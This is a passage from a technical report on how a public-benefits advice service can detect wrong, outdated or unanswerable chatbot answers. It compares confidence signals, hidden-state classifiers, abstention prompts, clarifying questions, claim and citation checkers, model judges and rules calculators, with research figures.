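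A change in benefits rules can make a model repeat the same error. In a state that applies the federal asset limit, a model that learned the old $4,500 figure may tell a 67-year-old with $4,600 in countable savings ten times out of ten that she has too much. That answer was correct until the limit rose in October 2026, and without new text in its input, the model gives the same signals as it did before the change.

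Retrieval can change this. If the search returns the new memorandum, some samples may use the new limit and others the old one, which would raise the entropy. But if the search returns an old page, the page matches what the model learned in training, and the wrong answer may look more certain than without retrieval.

### Classifiers trained on internal states

At each layer, a language model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. Hidden states can contain information about whether an answer is right that doesn't appear in the words. To use this information, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, save the hidden states and train a small classifier to predict from them which answers are wrong. Tan and colleagues used a small neural network whose input is the last token's hidden state, taken from the layer that worked best on a separate set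 of questions.

The classifier adds almost no time, since the model computes the hidden states anyway. But the operators need labelled answers to train it and access to the model's internals, which suppliers of closed models don't normally give. In Tan and colleagues' test, the classifiers scored lower when moved between trivia and science, especially on repeated errors, where the average fell from 0.81 to 0.75.

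Phillips and colleagues used a simpler classifier that takes only the model's hidden state for the question, so it can flag a question before the model writes an answer. On trivia questions, it did better than semantic entropy with Alibaba's Qwen3 4B (an AUROC of 0.89 against 0.84), worse with the Llama and Mistral models, and equally well with Google's Gemma 3 4B. Many of Qwen's wrong answers had almost zero semantic entropy, and the classifier often gave them a higher risk score than it gave correct answers with the same entropy.

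The two signals were only moderately correlated, so the researchers combined them into a single score. Across trivia and two sets of medical questions, the combined score generally ranked answers better and came closer to the chosen error targets than entropy alone. The clearest exception was on the hardest medical set, where adding the classifier to semantic entropy didn't reliably help the filter meet its targets. All four models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and gave short answers, so the gain may differ for larger models and for full explanations of a benefit rule.

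One variant avoids the sampling by training a classifier to predict from the hidden state whether semantic entropy would be high. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a way to reduce computation while retaining detection quality. However, the classifier learns to predict disagreement rather than error, so it should miss repeated mistakes, as sampling does.

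Internal states may also explain why stated confidence is so unreliable. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the hidden state as a point in a space with many dimensions. It found that one direction in that space tracks whether the answer is accurate and another tracks the confidence the model states. The two directions were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (0 means unrelated and 1 means the same). When the researchers read the accuracy signal and adjusted the hidden state so that the stated confidence matched it, calibration error fell substantially. Operators with access to the hidden state could use the accuracy signal directly instead of the stated confidence.

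A second model can supply hidden states too. Tan and colleagues gave each question and answer to another open model, trained a classifier on that model's hidden states, and combined its score with the first classifier's. The average AUROC on repeated errors rose from 0.81 to 0.86 when training and testing used the same question set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they used different sets. In a separate test on answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a classifier that used only the hidden states of the larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.87 on repeated errors, compared with 0.83 for one that used Qwen's own. A service with a closed answering model could try using a second model's hidden states alone, because the second model needs only the text of the question and answer.

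It works because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. The overlap could be larger on benefits questions, because two models that learned from the same old government pages would share the same outdated rules. In Vals AI's SNAP test, the weaker and stronger models also did badly at the same stages of a claim.

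### Why models guess

A model that signals doubt internally could decline to answer, but most models rarely do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace this to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict text. It can learn patterns that recur, such as grammar, but no pattern lets it work out a detail that appears only once, such as a stranger's birthday. The researchers show mathematically that this leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true.

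Later training is supposed to correct these errors, but the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each answer the same 70 of 100 questions correctly. One abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets three of them right and scores 73, but also makes 27 false statements. A developer who chooses models by score will choose the one that guesses. Public Benefits Bench has a similar incentive, because "I don't know" would meet few of the experts' criteria.

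*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes a scoring rule that would weaken this incentive by deducting points for errors but not for abstaining. In its summary of the paper, OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

The argument fits some benefits failures much better than others. Few documents are likely to mention Missouri's 274-day rule for removing unused benefits, so a model that answers from memory will probably have to guess, and its guesses should vary. But the model may have seen an outdated limit thousands of times in text written when the limit was correct. Better scoring can teach a model to abstain when its signals indicate low confidence, but a model that has learned the old limit thoroughly may show no sign of uncertainty.

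### Changing the rewards in the prompt

Training can make a model abstain more often. Zong and colleagues tested whether a service could instead change the incentive through the prompt alone. Their prompt, I-CALM, asks for a confidence figure and tells the model that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4, although no points are actually awarded. It also lists five principles, including telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

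If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points. This is more than 0.4 only if *p* is above 70%. A model that followed the rule and had accurate confidence estimates would therefore be wrong on at most 30% of the answers it released.

The main test used PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many about little-known people and things. When a model abstained, the researchers made it give its best guess anyway, so they could count how many withheld answers would have been wrong. They compared I-CALM with asking the question plainly, with letting the model say "I don't know" when uncertain, and with a threshold on stated confidence or token probability that released the same share of answers as I-CALM.

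| Model | Method | Coverage | Released error rate | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | 5% | 1% |
| | Permission to abstain | 29% | 22.0% | 88% | 53% |
| | Stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66% | 18% |
| | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 64% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain question | 99.9% | 44.4% | 0% | 0% |
| | Permission to abstain | 70.4% | 32.5% | 47% | 16% |
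| | Stated confidence | 70.6% | 33.0% | 48% | 15% |
| | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 50% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain question | 96.3% | 68.3% | 5% | 0% |
| | Permission to abstain | 0.2% | 12.1% | 100% | 99% |
| | Stated confidence | 44.7% | 57.1% | 64% | 36% |
| | Token probability | 44.7% | 60.5% | 60% | 45% |
| | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 69% | 20% |

I-CALM lowered every model's released error rate well below its level with the plain question, but never to the 30% that the points imply. Simply permitting the models to abstain had unpredictable effects, with Gemini still answering 70% of the questions and Llama answering almost none.

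In the two newer models, I-CALM did little or no better than a threshold on stated confidence. Zong and colleagues report that it improved the quality of abstention, measured as the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, by an average of 28.7%. This average combines a 78% gain for Llama, an old and small model, with a 16% gain for Gemini and an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini. For a service using a model like GPT-5 mini, setting a threshold on the model's stated confidence would work at least as well, and the operators could change the threshold without rewriting the prompt.

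The model also didn't maximize its expected score. In a test of extreme values with GPT-5 mini, apparently without the five principles, the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100. Answering would then give a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" only if the model was more than 99% likely to be right, but the released error rate hardly changed, going from 41.8% to 42.5%. When they instead raised the reward for "I don't know" from 0.4 to 40, that response always earned more points than answering. The error rate fell to 28.5%, but the model still released 68% of the answers it had right. A benefits service can't write the $900 cost of a wrong "no" into the prompt and expect the model to apply the right threshold.

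PopQA is also much harder for these models than benefits questions seem to be for today's best ones. If a system gave 100 wrong answers in 1,000 and I-CALM's rates for GPT-5 mini stayed the same, I-CALM would flag about 64 of the wrong answers and 173 of the correct ones. The error rate among released answers would fall from 10% to just under 5%, but only about a quarter of the flagged answers would be wrong.

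### Choosing among the signals

A service that uses a closed model can start with stated confidence, which takes almost no extra computation, and reserve repeated sampling for questions where an error would do serious harm. If the service has labelled answers, the most promising addition is a classifier trained on a second model's hidden states, because the other available signals catch few of the errors that the answering model repeats across samples. Operators who run an open model can combine this classifier with one trained on the answering model's own hidden states. To handle questions about a rule that changed after the model was trained, the service needs the rule's current text or a person who knows about the change.

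| Signal | Access needed | Extra work for each question | Failures it can catch | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities from the supplier, or an open model | None | Guesses, if the doubtful words carry enough weight in the score | Repeated errors, and one doubtful amount in a long reply |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few more words of output | Guesses at obscure facts, with some recent models | Confident errors, and most errors of small models |
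| Asking whether the answer is true | Probability of one token | One short call | Some changing errors and fewer repeated ones | Rules the model learned wrongly |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | Text only | About 10 to 25 more replies, plus comparisons | Answers that change between attempts | The same wrong answer every time |
| Classifier on the model's hidden states | Open model and labelled answers | Almost none | Changing errors and many repeated ones | Errors on new subjects or recently changed rules |
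| Classifier on a second model's hidden states | Open second model and labelled answers | One pass through the second model | Repeated errors that the second model doesn't share | Outdated rules that both models learned |
| Rewards stated in the prompt | Text only | A longer prompt | Guesses at obscure facts | Errors that the model makes with high confidence |

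## Recognising questions that cannot be answered as asked

Confidence scores estimate whether an answer is right, which helps only if the question has one right answer. The question about $10,000 in savings doesn't have one until the user names a state. A model might reply that savings don't matter in all ten of ten samples, with high token probabilities. That answer is correct for most Californians but would mislead a Texan.

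A system therefore has two reasons to withhold an answer. The model may not have learned the fact, as with Missouri's 274-day rule, in which case official text or a better model can help. Or the question may omit a necessary fact or rest on a false premise, so that even a perfect model can't answer it as asked. Researchers call a question answerable if it has a definite answer as worded.

Supplying a missing fact, such as the user's state, doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) tested two models without web search on three Medicaid income limits in every state and the District of Columbia, naming the place in each question. On 25 of the 153 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current limit and repeated it when asked again. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 10. A system that has asked for the user's state still needs to give the model that state's rule.

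### How often models answer anyway

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, some answerable and some not, to test whether models abstain when they should. It sorts the unanswerable questions into six kinds, shown here with invented benefits examples.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | "Will Congress raise SNAP benefits in 2030?" |
| False premise | "How much must I spend to get under California's asset limit?" (most households there have no limit) |
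| Stale | "What is the maximum benefit now?", put to a model trained before the last increase |
| Subjective | "Is it worth applying for $30 a month?" |
| Underspecified context | A user describes her family but not its income, then asks if it qualifies |
| Underspecified intent | "Can you help with my card?" |

Any reply that avoided a direct answer counted as an abstention, including one that expressed uncertainty or answered only part of the question. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the replies and was right on 88% of a sample that people had also labelled. This definition of abstention is lenient for a benefits service, because a vague warning that "rules vary" could count even if the system didn't ask where the user lived.

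Models abstained on almost all the unanswerable questions in some question sets and almost none in others. Larger Llama models did no better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Their reasoning often contained doubts, but they still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing facts. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

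Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the weakness has persisted in some newer ones. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, 2026) found the same disadvantage for reasoning models across six model families, with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers then trained several small models to stop reasoning once they had established whether information was missing, which improved abstention by 14.7% on average.

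The largest current models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice science questions. When the choices included the correct answer, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, the Claude models on 36% to 49% and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only five percentage points on average, and by 11 at most. Abstention depended far more on the model than on whether the choices included the correct answer. An operator who changes models could therefore see many more abstentions, or almost none, with little change in how well the model separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

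### Separate scores for confidence and answerability

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether one score can detect both wrong answers and unanswerable questions. Wagner put up to 300 questions, half of them unanswerable, to each of five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. He calculated the confidence score from the model's token probabilities. To predict answerability, he trained a classifier on the model's hidden state at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything.

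The table gives the average scores for Google's Gemma 2 2B, on a scale where 0 is the overall average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Score | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Confidence only partly separates correct answers from the rest, and unanswerable questions score slightly higher on it than wrong answers. Suppose each group's confidence scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold strict enough to release only 15% of replies to unanswerable questions would then withhold nearly 60% of the correct answers. The answerability score has the opposite weakness, since it barely distinguishes wrong answers from correct ones.

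Wagner therefore released an answer only if both scores passed their thresholds. He allowed the system to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and release at most 50% of the wrong answers. He chose the thresholds on one set of questions, calculated upper confidence bounds on a second and measured coverage on a third. On Llama 3.1 8B, the policy met both limits with 90% confidence and released 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a confidence threshold alone.

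These percentages represent 12 and 5 of just 16 correct answers. The policy met both limits on only two of the five models, and on the second, Qwen2.5 14B, it released 8 of 17 correct answers. Merging the two scores into one did slightly better on Llama, releasing 13 of 16 correct answers, but failed on the larger Qwen model.

The sets used to check the limits had only 18 to 22 wrong answers each. If a filter released none of 20 wrong answers, that would show only, with 95% confidence, that it releases fewer than 14% of wrong answers. A benefits service that wanted to guarantee a 90% catch rate would need more labelled wrong answers, however good the filter's scores were.

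The answerability classifier was also tested on questions that were easy to tell apart. It reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, but a simple classifier that used only the words of the question reached 0.87, because the unanswerable questions were about different subjects from the answerable ones. On real questions from an internet forum, about a quarter of which rested on a false premise, the hidden-state classifiers reached 0.69 to 0.73, while using the model's confidence gave 0.50 to 0.58, close to chance. The forum result is the better guide for benefits, where a question with an outdated premise looks much like any other.

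### Listing what an answer depends on

A service that can't read hidden states can have the model list the information it needs before it answers. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, calls this Chain-of-Self-Questioning. In its main version, the model scores its confidence in each piece of information from 0 to 1. If the average is at least 0.90, the model writes an answer from the pieces that passed; otherwise it abstains.

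Şenol tested 11 models on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 8.9%, while coverage fell from 100% to 87.6%. Among released answers, the error rate fell from 13.1% to 10.3%. All 11 models improved, but each withheld about 100 answers on average, and ordinary prompting had got 69% of those questions right. That implies the filter caught about 30% of wrong answers and withheld about 10% of correct ones. It also needed three model calls per question instead of one.

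The test measured whether models had learned the facts, and every question included the details needed to answer it. A benefits service would have to change the second step to check for missing details. For the $10,000 question, the model might list "state of residence" and "asset limit in that state", and the software would then check whether the user had supplied the state. A high confidence score for the limit doesn't show that the limit applies to the user, because the model may have assumed that the user lives in California.

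### Checks a service can build

A scope classifier sorts questions before they reach the answering model. It might send a question about an immigration appeal to a legal charity and let a question about SNAP income limits through. GOV.UK Chat, a public service, has a question router of this kind. Such a classifier can use vocabulary because questions on other subjects use different words. The forum test suggests that vocabulary helps much less in detecting false premises, since a classifier using only the words scored 0.59 on that task.

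Simply telling a model to look for false premises works badly. When Wagner gave Llama 3.1 8B that instruction, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. If 50 of a service's 1,000 questions had a false premise, the model would challenge 37 of those and about 540 of the others. Giving the instruction only when the answerability classifier gave a low score would reduce these numbers to 21 and 133. The model would still challenge about six sound questions for every false premise it challenged, and some of its challenges to false premises were wrong.

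A narrower check, which may be more practical, is to keep a dated list of beliefs that a rule change has made false, such as "veterans are exempt from the three-month limit", and search questions for them. When a question contains one, the system should correct the belief instead of declining to answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) applies this standard to a question about why a judge dissented from a ruling that she had joined. Refusing to discuss the case avoids a false statement but still fails, because the user needs to be told that the premise is wrong.

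To detect missing facts, experts can list the facts that could change the answer for each topic. A language model extracts the facts the user has given, and ordinary software compares them with the list. This check doesn't depend on the answering model showing any doubt. It should accept a state only if the user has named or selected it. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that the place a chatbot assumes depends partly on the language of the question, and that the guess can be wrong even when the answer reads well.

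The list should put decisive facts first. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal advice, separates facts that decide a case from those that affect only its details, and deducts points when other questions delay the decisive ones. Testers can score the check with a measure that *Thomson* (2026) uses for legal questions with missing facts. If *P* is the share of flagged gaps that are real and *R* is the share of real gaps flagged, the score is 5*PR*/(4*P* + *R*). When four facts are missing, a check that finds all four but also flags four that don't matter scores 0.83, while one that finds two and flags nothing else scores 0.56.

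### One question with four required facts

Suppose the list for SNAP eligibility has four entries: state, household size, whether anyone is aged 60 or over or disabled, and monthly income. The software releases an answer if the known facts settle the question, asks for a missing fact if it could change the answer, and routes the question to an adviser if the case depends on something the list doesn't cover. The table applies these three rules to people who each have $10,000 in the bank.

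| What the user has said | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | Ask for the state | The same savings are over the limit in Texas and ignored for most Californians |
| Lives in Texas | Release "normally no" | $10,000 is over the $5,000 limit for a household of any size or income |
| Lives in California | Ask for the other three facts | Eligibility depends mainly on income |
| California, alone, aged 35, not disabled, $1,800 a month | Release "you may qualify, so apply" | Her income is below the $2,660 limit |
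| California, alone, aged 67, $2,900 a month | Route | Her income is over the usual limit, but different tests apply from age 60 |
| New York, alone, aged 35, not disabled, $1,000 a month | Route | The state waives its asset limit only for households with earnings or costs of caring for a dependant |

The Texan doesn't have to give her income, because her savings are over the limit whatever she earns. But a wrong "no" would harm her, so the reply should mention money that doesn't count toward the limit, such as a recent federal tax refund, and her right to apply anyway.

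Age or disability can also decide eligibility by itself. In a state that applies the federal limits, $4,000 in savings disqualifies most households but not those with an older or disabled member.

The New York case shows a gap in the list. "Income" includes unemployment benefit as well as wages, but only wages count as earnings for the waiver. Experts could add a question about earnings and care costs for New Yorkers and then release more of these answers, but they would have to maintain such exceptions for every state.

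### What clarifying questions cost

Models scored higher in Public Benefits Bench when they could hold a conversation, but they seldom ask for facts without being told to. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two people judged that at least 96% of a sample of vague questions called for clarification. Without special instructions, Qwen3.5 27B asked for clarification on at most 2% of such questions. The two people could see the complete version of each question, which made the missing facts easier to spot.

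The evidence closest to public benefits comes from Chinese civil law. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had students describe court cases from memory as if seeking advice. Students without legal training included 68% of the key facts, and law students included 87%. When given descriptions with key facts missing, GPT-5.4 pointed out that information was missing only 7.3% of the time and went straight to predicting the outcome 41.3% of the time.

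The researchers then told newer models to ask when a crucial fact was missing, and tested them on a complete and an incomplete version of each of 432 cases. Claude Opus 5 recognised 83.6% of the incomplete versions but only 61.3% of the complete ones. If 300 of a service's 1,000 questions lacked a key fact and those rates carried over, the model would ask for clarification on about 251 of them and on about 271 of the 700 complete ones, so more than half of its requests would be unnecessary.

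Asking a user the wrong question can make the answer worse than asking nothing. Zhang and colleagues measured how well Claude Opus 5's predictions agreed with court verdicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It scored 0.43 without asking anything, 0.56 after questions that obtained the missing facts and 0.39 after questions that failed to obtain them. Another language model played the users, and scores fell when it gave vague replies at first or had to correct itself, both of which real claimants may do. A fixed list of required facts, chosen by experts in advance, should reduce the number of questions that miss the facts needed.

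Each extra turn also gives people a chance to leave. None of these experiments measured how many do, so a service would have to count them itself. If 1,000 people ask about savings without naming a state and 10% leave at each request for information, 100 will have left after one request and 190 after two. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) accordingly scores models on the burden of the conversation and on wasted questions, as well as on whether they work out what the user meant.

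People who answer clarifying questions may check the reply less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make, such as choosing a flat, with help from an AI assistant. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before it replied. Those participants were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the replies and accepted more of them unchanged, including replies that broke a stated requirement. They were more likely to accept such an error when it concerned a subject they had just answered a question about.

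A user who has just said she lives in Texas may assume that the limit in the reply is the one for Texas, but Feng's results show that it may not be. The reply should therefore name the state whose rule it uses, give the rule's date, and link to the official page.

A service can give the general rule along with its question, so that people who leave without answering still learn something. Someone who reads that the limit depends on the state, then closes the page without naming hers, at least knows that $10,000 may not rule her out.

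## Checking answers against the rules and the source documents

A confidence score can't show that a rule the model learned thoroughly has since changed, and asking for the user's state doesn't ensure that the reply uses that state's limit. Catching these failures takes information from outside the answering model. A system can check the retrieved text before the model writes, compare the finished answer with that text, have a second model judge the answer, and compare the answer's conclusion with a rules calculator's result.

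### Whether the retrieved text can answer the question

The passages that best match a question may not contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved text sufficient if a plausible answer exists given the information in it. A list of savings that SNAP doesn't count is relevant to the question about $10,000 in the bank, but it isn't sufficient because it doesn't give the limit on savings. A local office's page headed only "Orange County" isn't sufficient either, because California and Texas both have an Orange County.

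The researchers tested whether models could recognise sufficient text, using 115 general-knowledge questions they had labelled by hand. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 93%. Its reported precision and recall imply it caught 49 of the 53 insufficient texts (92%) and wrongly flagged 4 of the 62 sufficient ones (6%). A cheaper model, FLAMe, had the same false alarm rate but caught only 43 of the 53.

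This check is needed because models abstain less often when they are given retrieved text, even when the text doesn't contain the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieved text and on 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 19%.

Flagging every question with insufficient text would also withhold many correct answers, since the leading models of 2024 got 35% to 62% of such questions right. Some of those correct answers came from memory, and others were lucky guesses between two options. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate that its answer was correct. This raised the share of released answers that were correct by up to 2% to 10%, depending on the model, though the label added nothing for one small model on one question set. A benefits service has reason to be stricter, because an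 answer from memory may rest on last year's rule and the service has no passage to show the user.

A source text can be enough to answer a question and still be out of date. For example, the USDA text gives last year's $4,500 limit for households with an older or disabled member.

Software can check dates and places without a language model if operators store them with each passage. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *SNAP Eligibility* covers October 2026 to September 2027, so the software can stop using the page after that period. The page also describes a different asset limit that a household can use for 12 months in any five years, which an answer based only on federal text would miss.

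A recently revised document can still give an outdated figure. CustomsMobile's *Resource eligibility standards*, a copy of a federal regulation with a revision date of July 2026, gives the asset limit as $2,000, "as adjusted for inflation". A model could easily report $2,000, although the adjusted limit is $3,000.

Checking that an answer fits the user's location is harder because the answer may need both federal and state text. All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* describes SNAP tests in which models struggled to tell federal rules from state versions. The question set *SNAP scenarios* has a column that marks whether an answer depends on the state. A service could label its own topics the same way and flag any answer on a state-dependent topic if the search returned no text for the user's state.

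### Whether each statement follows from the text

Once the model has written an answer, software can split it into claims that each make sense alone. A language model then labels each claim as supported by the retrieved text, contradicted by it or not found in it. For example, a draft might tell a Texan that the asset limit is $5,000 and that her car doesn't count. The text supports the limit but contradicts the claim about the car, because Texas counts any of the car's value above $22,000. Checking the answer as a whole might miss this error because the main figure is right.

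In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested this kind of check on 85 decisions of New York's highest court. They had a language model write 3,396 claims about the decisions. The decisions supported a quarter of the claims and contradicted half. The remaining quarter added something that the decision didn't contain. Seven models then labelled each claim, with the full decision as input.

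On average, the models accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims and 15.4% of the claims with no support, and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the supported claims. Gemini 3 Flash Preview accepted fewer than 4% of either kind of unsound claim, but Demir and Canbaz had also used it to help build the test. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 81% of all claims correctly but accepted nearly half of those with no support. A service choosing a checker should ask for the share of unsupported claims it catches as well as its overall accuracy.

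The models were best at spotting altered conditions, such as "admissible if" changed to "admissible regardless of", which they judged correctly 97% of the time. They did worst on invented references to other cases, at 72%. They also sometimes relied on what they had learned in training instead of the decision. One decision gave only the section number of a traffic offence, and models often accepted a claim that described the offence in words, because the description was legally accurate. In a benefits service, a checker could likewise approve an outdated rule that it learned in training but that the retrieved page doesn't contain.

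Error rates per claim can make a system look better than it is. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) reports both the share of claims that lack support and the share of answers with at least one such claim. If 2% of claims lack support and each answer has ten claims, between 2% and 20% of answers contain an unsupported claim, depending on how often those claims fall in the same answers. A filter that wrongly flags 2.2% of supported claims would flag about 20% of fully supported ten-claim answers, if its mistakes were independent.

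*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* proposes weighting each claim by the harm an error in it would do. The weighted error is the total weight of the failed claims divided by the total weight of all claims. Suppose an answer has four claims about office hours and paperwork, each with a weight of 1, and one about an appeal deadline with a weight of 6. If only the deadline claim lacks support, the weighted error is 60%, compared with 20% without weights. Under this standard, a claim also fails if its source applies to a different place or period.

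If the model rewrites claims that fail the check, the answer can still be wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), which tests a claim checker on answers about heart disease, has a separate category for claims that rewriting made wrong. It also notes that a loop of checking and rewriting can end with no failed claims even though the answer is incorrect. A service that uses rewriting therefore needs to test the final answers as well as the checker.

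### Whether a citation supports the statement

A link to an official page helps the user only if the page supports the statement beside it. Conventional software can confirm that the page exists and contains the quoted words, but a model or a person has to judge whether a passage supports a paraphrase.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs, replacing the cited case in some and changing only the page number in others. The 13 models, one of them tested at two reasoning levels, caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The table gives results for wrong pages in court opinions, with an ordinary prompt and a stricter one that told the model to look for the specific statement on the page.

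| Model | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Catch rate, strict prompt | False alarm rate, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |

Verma concludes that the strict prompt made models flag more pages without making them better at telling wrong pages from correct ones. That fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but with the strict prompt Claude Opus 4.6 caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages, while its false alarm rate rose by one point. A service should test a strict prompt on its own model before ruling it out.

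The models often accepted a page because it was on the right subject. In one case, GPT-5 approved a page about competition between casinos as the source of a quotation about reading statements in context, and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something similar. In 92% of GPT-5's misses that involved a quotation, the quoted words were not on the page, so a plain text search could have caught most of these misses. Some of the other misses may not be real errors, because legal analysts agreed with the test's labels only 84% to 88% of the time, and a changed page number can still lead to a page that supports the statement.

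The closest equivalent in benefits is a link to the right manual but the wrong paragraph. A service can make such links easier to check by storing and citing short sections instead of whole documents.

### A second model as judge

A second model can read the question, the source text and the answer, and assess whether the answer would mislead. It can detect problems that checking each claim separately misses, such as an accurate reply to a different question. But a model checking live answers lacks the list of correct points that Vals AI gave its judge, and even with that list, the judge disagreed with experts on about a fifth of its verdicts.

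A model that judges answers tends to miss mistakes that it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they chose the same wrong answers themselves, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge.

A judge from another supplier doesn't necessarily miss fewer errors. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested a system that turns written policies on computer access into rules. A judge running on the same model as the system found 26 of 31 errors, and one from another model family found 24. The difference is too small to show which judge is better. In the errors that the check missed, the rule stayed close to the original wording but dropped a condition or named the wrong object.

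Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If their errors have an average correlation *r*, *n* judges are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. With the same correlation, a hundred judges would be equivalent to only about 4.6.

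Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even more overlap on a task close to claim checking, in which models decide whether one sentence follows from another. Nine models from seven families were worth about two independent judges, and the best single model did at least as well as the whole panel. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also reports that general language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judging model.

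The New York court test supports the same conclusion. A simple majority vote of the seven models would probably have done worse than the best model alone, because 158 claims, or 4.7%, were mislabelled by at least four models, while the best model mislabelled about 3%. Demir and Canbaz suggest that voting could reduce errors, because only eight claims were mislabelled by all seven.

A judge is therefore likely to help most when it has information the answering model lacked, such as the current text of the rule. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that judges share. A benefits service could build such a set from recently changed rules.

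### Comparison with a rules calculator

A rules calculator can catch errors that several language models share, because it doesn't rely on a model's recall of the law. The answering system extracts the household's facts from the conversation and enters them in the calculator. The filter flags the answer if it differs from the calculator's result.

The calculator can check answers about eligibility and amounts, such as whether a household's income is below the limit or how much the household would receive. It can't check answers about how to reschedule an interview in a particular county, which documents an office accepts as proof of income, or what to argue in an appeal. Many answers contain both kinds of information, so the calculator can confirm only part of them.

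Tax researchers already use calculators to test and assist language models. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), models fill in tax returns, and software compares the main lines with results that a conventional tax program has verified. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) had a model translate written tax rules and cases into formal logic, which a solver used to calculate the tax. They estimate that their best version would cost much less than the real-world average, including penalties for errors.

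*Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that covers 82 benefit programmes in New York City. GPT-4o turned a plain-English summary of each programme's rules into code. The software first runs the code with no facts about the household. When the code needs a missing fact, such as a child's age, the model asks the user, stores the reply and runs the code again.

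On simulated households based on population statistics, this system made the right decision 86.8% of the time. But only about 15% of the cases were eligible, so always answering "no" would have been right about 85% of the time. The system recognised 67% of the eligible cases, and 56% of its "yes" decisions were correct, which is better evidence of its performance. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step without code, those figures were 25% and 18%. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may do better, but a filter with these error rates would contradict many correct answers.

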